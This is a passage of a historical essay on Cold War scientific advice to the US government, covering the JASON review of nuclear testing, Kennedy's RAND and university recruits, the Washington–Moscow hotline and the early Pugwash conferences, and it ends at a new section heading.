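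Drell chaired a panel of fourteen that included Dyson and Richard Garwin, a physicist who also advised the White House. *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) reviewed each type of weapon that the United States planned to keep, using the records of more than 1,000 tests. The panel concentrated on the primary, a small fission bomb, boosted by a little fusion gas, that sets off the second stage of a hydrogen bomb. They compared the lowest yield that designers expected from each primary with the lowest yield that would still set off the second stage. The difference is the weapon's performance margin, and the panel judged every margin adequate.

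It then asked what tests of different sizes could add.

| Size of test (TNT equivalent) | What it might show | The panel's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 pounds | Whether an accident could set off a nuclear explosion | No present or expected need |
| Up to 100 tons | How fission begins, before boosting | Partial and possibly misleading |
| About 500 tons | Whether boosting starts properly | Useful only if the tests never stopped |
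| Over about 10,000 tons | Whether the repair of a seriously faulty weapon has worked | Might be necessary one day |

The 500-ton tests were the hardest case. They could show whether a rebuilt primary still worked, but weapons would keep ageing and the laboratories would keep rebuilding them. The tests would therefore have to continue for as long as the weapons existed, and the treaty would no longer be a complete ban. Drell and colleagues preferred to widen the margins, for example by changing the boost gas more often, and to pay for a permanent programme of inspection and repair. If a serious fault appeared anyway, the United States could use the treaty's standard withdrawal clause and test at full size.

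The JASON panel finished on 3 August. The next day a senator quoted its summary out of context to support $50 million for the smallest kind of test, and the Energy Department released the whole text. On 11 August Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. He signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. Finkbeiner credits JASON with making it possible for Clinton to sign. The timing makes this more convincing than most claims about expert influence, although Clinton already wanted a treaty.

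Opponents noticed that Drell had changed his mind. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* pointed out that as late as 1992 he had stood by an assessment that tests were still needed. But the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* reports that a later National Academy of Sciences panel agreed with his new position and found no need to test stockpile weapons periodically. The JASON panel had assumed that the United States would design no new weapons, so an official who wanted new warheads could accept all its calculations and still want to test.

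### Independence under clearance

Six months before the testing study, the activist Greg Mello questioned whether JASON was independent. The Energy Department had asked JASON to review the programme that was supposed to replace nuclear testing. In *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, Mello (1995) objected that the department had not asked which projects were essential or worth their cost, and that Drell and many other JASON members had close ties to the department. In August, Drell's panel said that confidence in the stockpile depended on steady funding for such a programme. This may well have been sound advice, but the department that paid for the study also stood to gain from it.

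JASON's members argue that secret science especially needs outsiders. Small groups of government scientists work on it in isolation and can't send their results out for peer review, so mistakes may survive for years. An official who suspects that his own advisers are holding back criticism out of politeness can ask JASON instead. The Pentagon cancelled an electric gun for tanks on JASON's advice, because making the gun small enough would have taken too many unlikely breakthroughs. Members believe they have saved the government billions of dollars on technologies that could never have worked. But JASON doesn't track what happens to its studies, and between half and three-quarters of them are classified, so outsiders can't check this.

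JASON's members seem free to tell an agency that it is wrong, partly because they have other jobs and can afford to lose the contract, but they are much less free to tell anyone else. In 1966 only people with clearances could have shown McNamara how poor his figures on the Ho Chi Minh Trail were. When he built the barrier and continued the bombing, those clearances also barred his advisers from telling the public what they had told him. Even an unclassified study belongs to the agency that ordered it. The Department of Agriculture refused to release one on crops, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019).

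### The contract since 2019

By spring 2019, JASON's subjects had changed a good deal, and it had published a report on artificial intelligence for the Pentagon in January 2017. That spring the Pentagon let the group's main contract lapse, which surprised JASON's chair, Russell Hemley. In POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats* he called the group "a bargain" at about $7 million, an amount the Pentagon spent every six minutes.

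The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, stepped in with a contract that ran until January 2020. It paid $5 million for three studies, including a classified one on how the plutonium in warheads ages, and then extended the contract for up to a year, as Defense Daily reported. After members of both parties protested, Congress ordered the Pentagon in December 2019 to make a new agreement with JASON. According to the U.S. Congress' *Conference report to Accompany S. 1790* (2019), House and Senate negotiators wanted the agreement to resemble the old contracts, but with responsibility moved from the Pentagon's research office to the office that buys weapons.

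The Pentagon then requested no money for JASON in its next budget, so the House of Representatives added $3 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides*. In December 2020 MITRE, a non-profit contractor, was administering the group, and the Pentagon was preparing to invite bids for that work. JASON was still active in 2024, when the National Science Foundation published the group's study of research security. Its main sponsor in 2026 is not publicly clear.

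## Kennedy's recruitment of RAND and university experts

JASON's members advised the government in the summer and went back to teaching in the autumn. When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, other experts took full-time posts in Washington, where they could write the budgets and orders they had previously only commented on.

| Recruit | Background | Post under Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
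| McGeorge Bundy | Dean at Harvard | National security adviser |
| Carl Kaysen | Harvard economist | Bundy's staff, then his deputy |
| Jerome Wiesner | MIT engineer | Science adviser |
| Walt Rostow | MIT economic historian | Bundy's deputy, then head of policy planning at the State Department |
| Abram Chayes | Harvard law professor | Legal adviser at the State Department |
| Charles Hitch | RAND economist | Comptroller of the Defense Department |
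| Alain Enthoven | Former RAND economist | Hitch's deputy |
| Paul Nitze | Former State Department official | Head of the Pentagon's Office of International Security Affairs |
| Henry Rowen | RAND economist | Nitze's deputy |
| John McNaughton | Harvard law professor | Nitze's deputy for arms control |

Rowen had helped write the bomber-base study, and Wiesner had chaired the board behind the *Daedalus* issue. The Office of International Security Affairs (ISA) dealt with alliances, military aid and arms control. According to the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, people thought of it as a small hybrid of the State and Defense Departments. Its head had direct access to Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, and went with him to National Security Council meetings.

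### How they got the jobs

Kennedy was a senator from Massachusetts, and professors at Harvard and MIT, including Wiesner and Rostow, had advised him before the election. Nitze first supported Hubert Humphrey and switched to Kennedy when Humphrey left the race. At Kennedy's request, he then helped write a report on nuclear strategy, including whether the United States should try to be able to win a nuclear war or only to stop the Soviets from winning one. He submitted it the day after the election.

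Kennedy offered Nitze a choice of three posts. Nitze turned down national security adviser because he thought the job unimportant, though Bundy went on to make it one of the most powerful in the government. He chose deputy secretary of defense, but McNamara insisted on picking his own deputy. Robert Lovett, a former defense secretary who was helping Kennedy fill the cabinet, then offered Nitze the post of assistant secretary for international security affairs (ISA). Nitze had recommended his friend Dean Rusk for secretary of state. Rusk ran the Rockefeller Foundation, which had funded a research center of Nitze's, and Lovett chaired the foundation's board. An expert without such connections would have found it much harder to get a job, however good their ideas.

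McNamara came from the Ford Motor Company and had worked on bombing statistics during the Second World War. He liked problems he could put into numbers. Hitch had just published *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960) with his RAND colleague Roland McKean. McNamara admired the book and hired Hitch to run the Pentagon's finances.

McNamara could put too much confidence in analysis. Nitze once complained that scientists were giving him conflicting advice about the sensors needed to monitor a test ban. McNamara told him to write fifty important issues on fifty cards, bring together the experts on each one, and make fifty decisions. Nitze did so, and later admitted that several of the decisions had been wrong.

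Nitze also wanted Thomas Schelling to be his deputy for arms control. Schelling preferred to stay at Harvard and recommended McNaughton, a friend who taught law there. When McNaughton protested that he knew nothing about arms control, Schelling said it was easy and that he would teach him. Two years later McNaughton was in Moscow with the delegation that negotiated the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and in 1964 he became head of ISA, where he helped plan the war in Vietnam.

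McNaughton's career suggests that an able lawyer can learn the subject in months, which weakens the argument that governments must train specialists a decade ahead. However, he could learn so quickly because others had already spent time developing the ideas. Schelling and Halperin had begun their primer at the Harvard–MIT summer study of 1960, with funding from the two universities and the Ford Foundation, according to Epicenter's *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control*. If Nitze had needed a deputy in 1955, McNaughton would have had no such book to read and perhaps no teacher.

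### Hitch's budget

Before 1961 the Army, Navy and Air Force each drew up a budget for the coming year, divided into categories such as personnel and construction. This made it hard to see how much the country was spending on a particular purpose. The Navy's missile submarines and the Air Force's bombers would both retaliate after a Soviet attack, but the submarines competed for money with other ships and the bombers with other aircraft, rarely with each other. A one-year budget also made new weapons look cheap, because most of their costs came in later years.

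Hitch grouped spending by purpose, so that submarines, bombers and land-based missiles all appeared under strategic retaliatory forces, and he projected the costs several years ahead. Enthoven's analysts could then work out which combination served that purpose for the least money. RAND had been making such comparisons since the late 1940s, but it had to persuade the Air Force to act on them, while Hitch and Enthoven worked for the secretary of defense, who decided what to buy.

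On 20 February 1961, a month after taking office, McNamara recommended spending an extra $2 billion on defence. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, a guide to the administration's national security papers, records that he chose to speed up the Navy's Polaris missiles rather than the Air Force's Minuteman because Polaris was invulnerable. As a hypothetical example, if a fifth of land-based missiles and two-thirds of submarine missiles would survive a surprise attack, 300 missiles on submarines would leave as many survivors as 1,000 on land. Wohlstetter had made the same argument about bombers on exposed airfields, and the Pentagon now used it to decide what to buy first.

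### A thousand Minutemen

During the campaign, Kennedy accused the Republicans of letting the Soviets get ahead in missiles. Wiesner knew from secret intelligence that this was probably untrue. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), he said he felt he could not break the security rules, but had tried to have Eisenhower's staff brief Kennedy's and had discouraged the campaign from stressing the subject.

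Wiesner and Kaysen told Kennedy soon after the inauguration that there was no missile gap. New intelligence estimates in June and September confirmed this, but that autumn McNamara still recommended a much larger force than Eisenhower had planned.

| | Eisenhower's last plan | McNamara's plan, autumn 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman missiles | 540 by mid-1964 | 1,000 by mid-1967 |
| Polaris missiles | 304, on 19 submarines | 656, on 41 submarines |

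The total of the two forces nearly doubled, from 844 to 1,656, though the dates differ and Eisenhower's successor might have ordered more in any case.

Wiesner and Kaysen argued for 400 missiles. They lost, and so did the Bureau of the Budget, which also wanted cuts. Wiesner recalled McNamara telling Kennedy that after so much talk of a missile gap they would "get murdered" in Congress if they asked for fewer than a thousand. Kennedy accepted this, and Wiesner thought he may have been right to. (Twenty-five years afterwards, Wiesner's memory was not exact. He put Eisenhower's limit at 200.)

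The Air Force wanted far more than McNamara's 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a number in between. His figure was therefore a limit as well as an increase, and the United States never deployed more. But the limit seems to have come more from bargaining with Congress and the generals than from any calculation of how many missiles deterrence required.

The recruits also disagreed about what the missiles were for. Nitze's transition report called for a secure retaliatory force with some ability to win a war. McNamara's first plan also leaned towards counterforce, on the grounds that destroying Soviet weapons would limit the damage to the United States and its allies. He rejected both a small force aimed only at cities and an all-out first-strike force, which he thought was unachievable and would speed up the arms race. By November 1962 he had ranked a protected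 retaliatory force above counterforce, and in 1963 he began calling the main requirement "assured destruction". This was close to Schelling's position, but by then McNamara had already set the number of missiles.

### Locks on the weapons

Eisenhower had sent thousands of nuclear weapons to Europe, and some were mounted on allied countries' aircraft and missiles with only a few American guards. In 1958, a RAND team under Fred Iklé studied accidental and unauthorised explosions and recommended mechanical locks, among other precautions. Members of Congress who toured the European bases at the end of 1960 came back alarmed. Engineers at the Sandia weapons laboratory then developed a lock that kept a weapon from working until someone entered a code held by a higher authority.

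Wiesner pressed for the locks, and in June 1962 Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe. McNaughton described them publicly in a speech that December, partly in the hope that the Soviets would build their own. The locks are a good example of Schelling's argument that one side could make both safer without a treaty. RAND deserves only some of the credit, since the congressmen and the weapons engineers were at least as important. Strategic Air Command resisted locks on its own missiles for years.

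### Advice Kennedy did not take

Kennedy overruled Wiesner on nuclear testing too. After the Soviets broke the moratorium in 1961, Wiesner advised against resuming American tests. He thought the Soviets had caught up in some respects and might be slightly ahead in one or two. But he argued that none of the planned tests was essential to a weapon the country needed, because the laboratories could build the same weapons without testing, only a little less efficiently. The armed forces, Congress and the newspapers wanted tests, and Kennedy resumed atmospheric testing in April 1962. Wiesner called the decision more political than technical, and admitted he did not disagree with Kennedy's judgement of the politics.

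Experts in office did not always argue for restraint either. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kaysen and Rowen worked out how the United States might carry out a small first strike on Soviet nuclear forces. Rowen used the same skills he had used for years to calculate how many American bombers would survive a Soviet surprise attack. In Digital Commonwealth's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Carl Kaysen, 1986*, Kaysen answered critics of the study by saying that he and Rowen had never urged anyone to use the plan.

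### An agency for arms control

Wiesner wanted to give the government a "vested interest in arms control". Thousands of people in the armed services and weapons laboratories depended on new weapons for their careers, and hardly anyone had a career in limiting them. After the failed talks of 1958, Killian's committee had asked for a permanent staff. In 1960 the State Department set up a small Disarmament Administration, and Kennedy proposed a research institute while criticising Eisenhower for neglecting arms control. Humphrey's essay in the *Daedalus* issue discussed how the government should organise arms control.

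John McCloy, a Republican lawyer and banker, spent much of 1961 advising Kennedy on the proposed Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which Congress created on 26 September. Its first director, William Foster, had led the American delegation to the Surprise Attack Conference. He was also a Republican, which helped reassure the Senate. Foster later told The Foreign Service Journal that most people had regarded arms control as "a sort of pastime" before Kennedy's support made it respectable.

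Goodby, who worked on the test ban at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), makes the best case for the agency in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*. ACDA took over the State Department's test ban negotiators and added scientists, whom the State Department lacked. In the summer of 1962, its staff drafted both treaties that Britain and the United States offered that August. Officials spent weeks on the inspection clauses of the comprehensive ban but approved the limited one with little discussion because hardly anyone expected the Soviets to accept it. When Khrushchev changed his mind a year later, the negotiators in Moscow had a text ready and needed only ten days.

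ACDA also kept the test ban on the agenda in early 1963, after talks about inspections collapsed. Rusk preferred an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons, and his Soviet expert, Llewellyn Thompson, thought Khrushchev was too busy quarrelling with China. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, proposed sending special envoys to Moscow. Goodby drafted a letter to Khrushchev, which Foster sent to the White House on 10 April. Kennedy used parts of it when he and Macmillan settled the final version, and Khrushchev agreed to receive the envoys.

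Goodby thinks that without ACDA the treaty would probably have been delayed until a second Kennedy term. He may overrate his own work, and he grants that British pressure might have mattered as much. The Atomic Energy Commission had also suggested an atmospheric ban in 1958. Still, Kennedy's use of the draft letter shows that ACDA had some influence.

The agency had little power of its own. It was tiny beside the Pentagon, and Goodby remembers the White House calling its papers "State Department" papers. In September and December 1962, Foster recommended that the United States stop atmospheric tests on its own, but Kennedy didn't announce this until the following June. Goodby thinks ACDA could succeed only when a president protected its right to give independent advice. Richard Nixon gave the agency much less protection. In 1973 his administration cut its budget from $10 million to $6.6 million,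 and its spending on outside research by three-quarters. In 1999, after a long campaign by the Republican senator Jesse Helms, ACDA closed and the State Department absorbed its work. The vested interest that Wiesner had wanted was never strong enough to prevent the cuts or the closure. In *An ambitious arms control agenda requires a new organization*, Goodby and Koplow later called for a new agency.

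### If Nixon had won

Some of the recruits' ideas were much older than others. RAND had started working out how to protect the bomber force ten years earlier and had been comparing the costs of whole weapons systems for even longer. The idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons came from a study about three years old. Arms control theory was no older than that, and its primer came out only after Kennedy took office. The expertise existed before Kennedy wanted it because the Air Force had paid for much of it and Eisenhower's need for advice on inspections had prompted much of the rest.

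Whether the government would use this expertise depended partly on luck. Kennedy won the election by fewer than 120,000 votes out of nearly 69 million. Nixon, his opponent, would also have had experts to call on, since Enthoven had joined the Pentagon in 1960, under Eisenhower, and Killian's committee was already in the White House. Many of the experts had ties to both parties. Roswell Gilpatric, the Democrat McNamara chose as his deputy, had served on a defence panel sponsored by the Rockefeller family and led Democrats for Nelson Rockefeller, a Republican, in 1958, according to Time's *Brains Behind the Muscle*. Henry Kissinger had directed the panel's studies.

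Nixon would probably have adopted some of the same measures, especially more Polaris submarines, which Eisenhower had already begun to buy. The locks on nuclear weapons had support in Congress regardless of who was president. Hitch's budget seems less likely without McNamara, because Eisenhower's defense secretaries could have hired RAND's economists to do the same thing but had not. ACDA also depended heavily on Kennedy, although a Republican president might have kept the smaller office in the State Department.

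When Nixon became president in 1969, he made Kissinger his national security adviser. Halperin joined as a consultant to the National Security Council, as The Harvard Crimson reported, and helped prepare for SALT I. So did Helmut Sonnenfeldt, who had been instrumental in creating ACDA, according to ADST's *Stopping the Madness through Arms Control and Disarmament* (2016). Their appointments show that a Republican president could use the same experts, but not that Nixon would have done so in 1961. Halperin was 22 then, and by 1969 he had worked in McNamara's Pentagon, so Nixon was hiring an experienced official.

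## The Washington–Moscow hotline

Thomas Schelling helped to start the idea of the hotline, but he stayed at Harvard when Nitze offered him a job and took no part in the negotiations. On 20 June 1963, about six weeks before they signed the test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline, their first arms control agreement with each other. Unlike a test ban, it needed no inspectors or seismology, and its purpose was obvious. There was so little to be expert about that the hotline is a hard case for people who think expertise matters.

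### Schelling, Gorkin and the telephone

In a March 1957 essay, Schelling argued that two countries trying to keep a war limited would have to communicate while they fought, and that keeping channels open was an obvious precaution. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, calls him the father of the hotline and dates the first unsuccessful attempt to propose a link between the leaders to 1958. Schelling later credited *Red Alert*, a 1958 novel about an unauthorised American nuclear attack, with making governments more aware of the value of direct contact.

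According to Thacher's *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers* (1990), Schelling suggested the idea to Henry Owen, a planner at the State Department. Owen then convinced Gerard Smith, who ran the policy planning staff and had served on the 1958 working group on surprise attack. Thacher is vague about dates and mentions Schelling's work for the Defense Department in 1961, but Smith left the planning staff that January, so Owen probably spoke to him earlier.

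Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, also campaigned publicly for a hotline. On 20 March 1960 he printed an open letter asking Eisenhower and Khrushchev for a direct telephone line, open day and night with interpreters standing by, to prevent an accidental war. Thousands of readers wrote in support, and Gorkin appealed personally to Kennedy, Nixon and Khrushchev. Kennedy thanked him in April 1963 in a letter that Gorkin published, according to This Day in Quotes, a website about famous phrases.

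Schelling has the better claim to have influenced officials, because Thacher can name the people who passed Schelling's idea on. Kennedy's letter is weaker evidence for Gorkin's influence, since a president has other reasons to be polite to the editor of a popular magazine. But the hotline probably had no single inventor. Schelling himself called it "not a great idea, just a good one" in 1965, and Gorkin pointed to Strategic Air Command's existing red emergency telephones as a model.

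### What the CIA thought of it

In April 1961, eighteen months before the Cuban Missile Crisis, the CIA's Board of National Estimates considered the possible effects of a telephone link between Washington and Moscow. *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961) begins with the case of a missile or bomber that has escaped control. The country that launched it could call to warn the other side, which would probably believe the warning, because a country planning a surprise attack would be unlikely to start with one weapon and then announce it.

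General assurances are less convincing, since an attacker would give them too. In the earlier example of two countries with exposed bombers, B attacked because it put the chance of an attack by A at 60%, just above the threshold of 55%. Suppose that A sends B a message first. If A would send the same words whether or not it was about to attack, B learns nothing and still strikes. If an attacker would send them only one time in ten, and a peaceful country always would, the chance of an attack falls to

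0.06 / (0.06 + 0.40) ≈ 13%,

and B waits. A fast line is therefore most useful to a leader who can say something that an attacker would avoid saying.

The CIA's analysts saw other difficulties. A leader might be away from the telephone, would need an interpreter, and might not know why his own forces had taken the action that alarmed the other side. Governments often deliberately keep their intentions unclear in a crisis, and a leader could use the line to demand answers that the other did not want to give. Khrushchev might call every time an American RB-47 flew near Soviet territory. The analysts also expected China, West Germany and France to suspect the superpowers of settling matters without them.

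Others in Washington had simpler objections. State Department officials did not want the president talking to Khrushchev without their knowledge, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned of Russian tricks. The John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, organised its own letter-writing campaign against the link.

### A clause in a disarmament treaty

Kennedy's disarmament programme of September 1961 proposed only a commission that might study dangers including "failure of communication". On 18 April 1962 American diplomats in Geneva proposed "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government and with the UN secretary general. The Soviet draft treaty of March 1962 had offered nothing on accidental war, but on 16 July Soviet diplomats replied by adding amendments that included better communications between heads of government. The official American history printed with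 the hotline agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), records both proposals.

Both governments had now proposed the telegraph line in writing, but neither could act on it until they agreed on disarmament. The Soviet Union would not separate its measures from the rest of its plan for general and complete disarmament. Moscow was not solely to blame, though, because the American clause was also part of a draft disarmament treaty.

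### Nearly twelve hours

On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a private letter suggesting a way to end it. The American embassy in Moscow received the letter at about a quarter to ten in the morning, Washington time. The State Department began to receive the text at about six in the evening and had all 3,000 words soon after nine, nearly twelve hours after the letter reached the embassy.

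The next morning, before Kennedy had answered, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter with a tougher demand, that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. On 28 October Khrushchev also used the radio to announce that he was withdrawing the Soviet missiles from Cuba. The first letter may have taken unusually long, since Time reported the following spring that some exchanges had taken as long as seven hours. But even seven hours was a long time when either side might have started shooting.

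Slow communication may also have helped a little. Kennedy had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and chose to answer the milder one, which might have been harder if they had been talking by telephone.

On 12 December the United States submitted a paper in Geneva on reducing the risk of war by accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. It again included a link between capitals, but the Americans now said that governments could adopt the measures separately, which was the important change in their position. The Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963. Miller writes that Washington had not expected this and attributed it to the Cuban crisis. That explanation is probably right, but the Soviets took almost four months to answer, so fear alone may not explain it.

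### Building the line

Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin, the American and Soviet representatives in Geneva, arranged to begin talks on 9 April, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. “Hot Line” Interest*. Mason Willrich, an official at Kennedy's new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, drafted the American delegation's instructions. The two delegations held nineteen sessions between 6 May and 20 June.

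Gorkin had wanted a telephone, Schelling had suggested direct dialling, and the CIA had studied a voice link, but the governments chose teleprinters, which type out messages sent by telegraph. Time reported that Kennedy worried a few heated words on the telephone might lead to war. Jack Matlock, a former American ambassador to Moscow, similarly says in The World's *US Russia hotline celebrates 50th anniversary* (2013) that writing takes some of the emotion out of a message. Writing also gives translators and advisers time to work and leaves a record of the exact words.

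The *Memorandum of Understanding* set out the practical details:

- The main circuit ran by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup.
- Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian. Each country gave the other four sets of teleprinters so that it could print messages in the sender's alphabet.
- The Soviet Union bought its encoding machines from the United States. Each side supplied the coding tapes that the other needed to read its messages, and delivered them through the other's embassy in its own capital.
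- The Soviets paid for the cable from Moscow to Helsinki, the Americans paid for Washington to London, and they split the cost of the stretch in between.

The tapes carried random characters that the operators used only once. This kept the messages secret without either side having to show the other its more sensitive encryption methods.

The link opened on 30 August 1963 and carried 66 words a minute. At that speed, Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962 would have arrived in about 45 minutes, plus translation time. The Americans sent a sentence about a quick brown fox that contained every letter of the alphabet, and the Soviets replied with a description of the sun setting over Moscow. According to Maranzani, the Americans could not read the reply until technicians adjusted the machines.

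Operators kept testing the line around the clock. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the Pentagon's test messages included the rules of golf and praise of chili, and that Moscow sent an account of seventeenth-century Russian hairstyles. The tests were needed because the cable ran through several countries where many people did not know it was there. A Danish bulldozer driver reportedly cut it in 1965, a Finnish farmer ploughed through it, and a thief supposedly stole twenty feet of it.

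### The 1967 war and after

The hotline's first reported use in a crisis came in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Jordan and Syria. The United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides, and their leaders exchanged twenty messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were on their way to investigate, so that the Soviets would not mistake them for an attack. Schelling and Gorkin had wanted the line for much the same purpose.

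Two days later Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped within hours, warning of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe." Johnson thought he had to look tough and moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. The danger passed partly because the Israelis had finished capturing the Golan Heights and were ready to stop. Miller, whose account draws on the declassified messages, concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment. But Kosygin might have made his threat anyway, and Johnson might have been better off hearing it quickly.

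Neither leader used the hotline in the tense weeks before the war. Once they did, their exchanges moved faster than ordinary diplomacy, and according to research Miller cites, they failed to take account of an important meeting between diplomats. In 1971 Henry Kissinger helped draft a hotline message about the war between India and Pakistan, in order, he wrote, "to keep up the pressure." Ten years earlier, CIA analysts had expected Khrushchev to use a hotline this way.

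American and Soviet negotiators agreed on the first major upgrade in September 1971, during SALT I. It added two satellite circuits, which went into service in January 1978. Unlike the original cable, they could not be cut by farmers in third countries. A companion agreement on nuclear accidents specified some of the situations in which the two sides would use the line. They added fax machines in the 1980s so that leaders could send maps, and switched to email in 2008.

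None of this solved the problem that interested Schelling most, which was how the two governments could stop a nuclear war once it had begun. Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist whom Miller quotes, judged in 1991 that the hotline was not designed to work during a war and would not survive a nuclear exchange.

### Crises and ready-made proposals

The economist Milton Friedman argued that a crisis makes change possible and that politicians then adopt whatever proposals are available. People who work on ideas before governments want them often make the same argument. The hotline seems to fit it very well. Diplomats had the proposal by April 1962, the Cuban missile crisis came that October, and the two governments signed an agreement in June 1963.

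But the proposal was also available during the Berlin crisis of 1961. By that summer Gorkin had been writing about it for more than a year and the CIA had analysed it. In August East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, and in October American and Soviet tanks faced each other across the border. Still, neither government hurried to install a hotline. It was less obvious to the leaders then than during the Cuban missile crisis that slow messages could get them killed.

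The hotline was one of many proposals available in 1962. American and Soviet diplomats had both suggested advance notice of large military movements and exchanges of military missions, and the Americans had also wanted observation posts at airfields and transport centres. The paper of 12 December proposed several measures, but the two governments agreed only on the hotline. It addressed the problem they had just had, cost little, and did not let either side observe the other's forces. A proposal without these advantages may not be adopted after a crisis. American officials considered a hotline with China in March 1971, before Kissinger's first visit to Beijing, but the two countries did not agree on one until 1998.

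Preparation probably saved some months. By October 1962 the American government had accepted the idea over the objections of some of its own officials, and Soviet diplomats had endorsed the principle in July, so after the crisis Stelle and Tsarapkin could spend their time on cables and coding tapes. It is unlikely to have saved much more, because Kennedy and Khrushchev had just spent days waiting for each other's letters and would surely have thought of a faster way to send them. The hotline carried written messages rather than speech, which was perhaps the best feature of its design but not what the early advocates had proposed.

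Opening the line a few months earlier also turned out not to matter, since its first reported use in a crisis came almost four years later. Johnson could still have used the line in 1967 if the agreement had come in 1965. But nobody could have known that in 1963, and a few months of extra protection against nuclear war were worth having.

In 1984 Schelling complained that the hotline had led to few other preparations for calming a crisis, such as ways to exchange reassuring information or hold a summit at short notice. Washington and Moscow did agree in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff could exchange information every day without involving their leaders. Measures like these needed more thought than a telegraph line, because somebody had to decide in advance what information would reassure a frightened enemy.

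The equipment for a hotline had existed since the late 1950s. If the two governments had installed one when Gorkin published his letter, Kennedy and Khrushchev would have had it during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Schelling and Gorkin had the idea before the crisis, but they could not get officials to treat it as urgent.

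## Pugwash and the Soviet experts

Khrushchev readily understood the purpose of a telegraph line, but some other American proposals were much harder to explain in Moscow, especially the idea that a country might be safer if it left its cities undefended against missiles. Americans had worked out the reasoning mostly among themselves, and a treaty would need somebody in the Soviet government to find it convincing, or at least useful. The Pugwash conferences gave scientists from the two countries a chance to discuss such ideas, which they had almost entirely lacked in the mid-1950s.

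### The manifesto and the first conference

The philosopher Bertrand Russell read out the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London on 9 July 1955. Eleven people had signed it, including Albert Einstein, and nine of them had won Nobel Prizes. They warned that hydrogen bombs had put the whole human race in danger, and they asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully and scientists to meet and discuss the danger. The only signatory from the Soviet bloc was Leopold Infeld, a Polish physicist.

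Two years later, 22 scientists, four of them Soviet, met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The organisation that grew out of this meeting was deliberately elitist, as Kraft and Sachse (2020) explain in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*. It held conferences once or twice a year, and a committee of senior scientists decided whom to invite, often on personal recommendation. By 1967 about 430 people had attended at least one conference. Participants hoped to influence governments quietly, through people they knew in office. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who served as secretary general, claimed that they came "representing nobody but ourselves", but in practice they often argued along national lines.

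Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the first conference. He was publicly friendly with Khrushchev and received the International Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. A Soviet interpreter later recalled that the leadership didn't take Eaton's offers to mediate seriously but wanted the propaganda. His Soviet ties were awkward for the Western scientists, whose critics already called them communist stooges. In October 1960 three of them wrote to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to explain his role. They said Eaton had funded three conferences in Canada and much of a fourth in Austria, according to *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse 2020).

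The organisers also tried to protect their reputation by inviting Westerners with varied politics, including some with government connections. Those connections later proved useful in other ways.

### Who could come from Moscow

Russell had sent a draft of the manifesto to the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who replied in cautiously favourable terms and asked for a meeting to edit the text. According to Lüscher (2020), who used the records of the Soviet Pugwash committee, the Presidium of the Communist Party's Central Committee, the country's highest political body, had approved the reply. The meeting never took place, and no Soviet scientist signed. When Russell's supporters held a conference in London that August, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and a deputy foreign minister put together a delegation of four, and the Presidium approved the names.

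The chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, a party member since 1932 and one of the Academy's most senior officials, led the Soviet Pugwash group. After his trips abroad he reported at length to the Central Committee, and sometimes to Khrushchev. His reports and the Soviet newspapers both stressed how closely Pugwash agreed with Soviet policy. Lüscher thinks the scientists were loyal both to the party and to their foreign colleagues. The government might never let a delegate travel again if he contradicted it too loudly, but he would be useless to the Westerners if he only recited its positions. The reporting probably made delegates guarded, but it also meant that Soviet leaders might hear a Western scientist's good argument.

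Soviet and American scientists sometimes came up with new ideas together. At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, they discussed how to monitor a nuclear test ban. The Soviet government did not want foreign staff living at seismic stations on its territory, and the US government did not trust records that only Soviet staff had handled. The scientists proposed sealed automatic stations that would record earthquakes and explosions without a crew. An international body would collect the records and check that the seals were intact.

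In December, about three months after the conference, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations. No other Pugwash idea reached a Soviet leader so quickly. But the stations could not replace on-site inspections, and the talks then stalled over inspections. The limited treaty of 1963 needed neither the stations nor the inspections.

### Paul Doty's group

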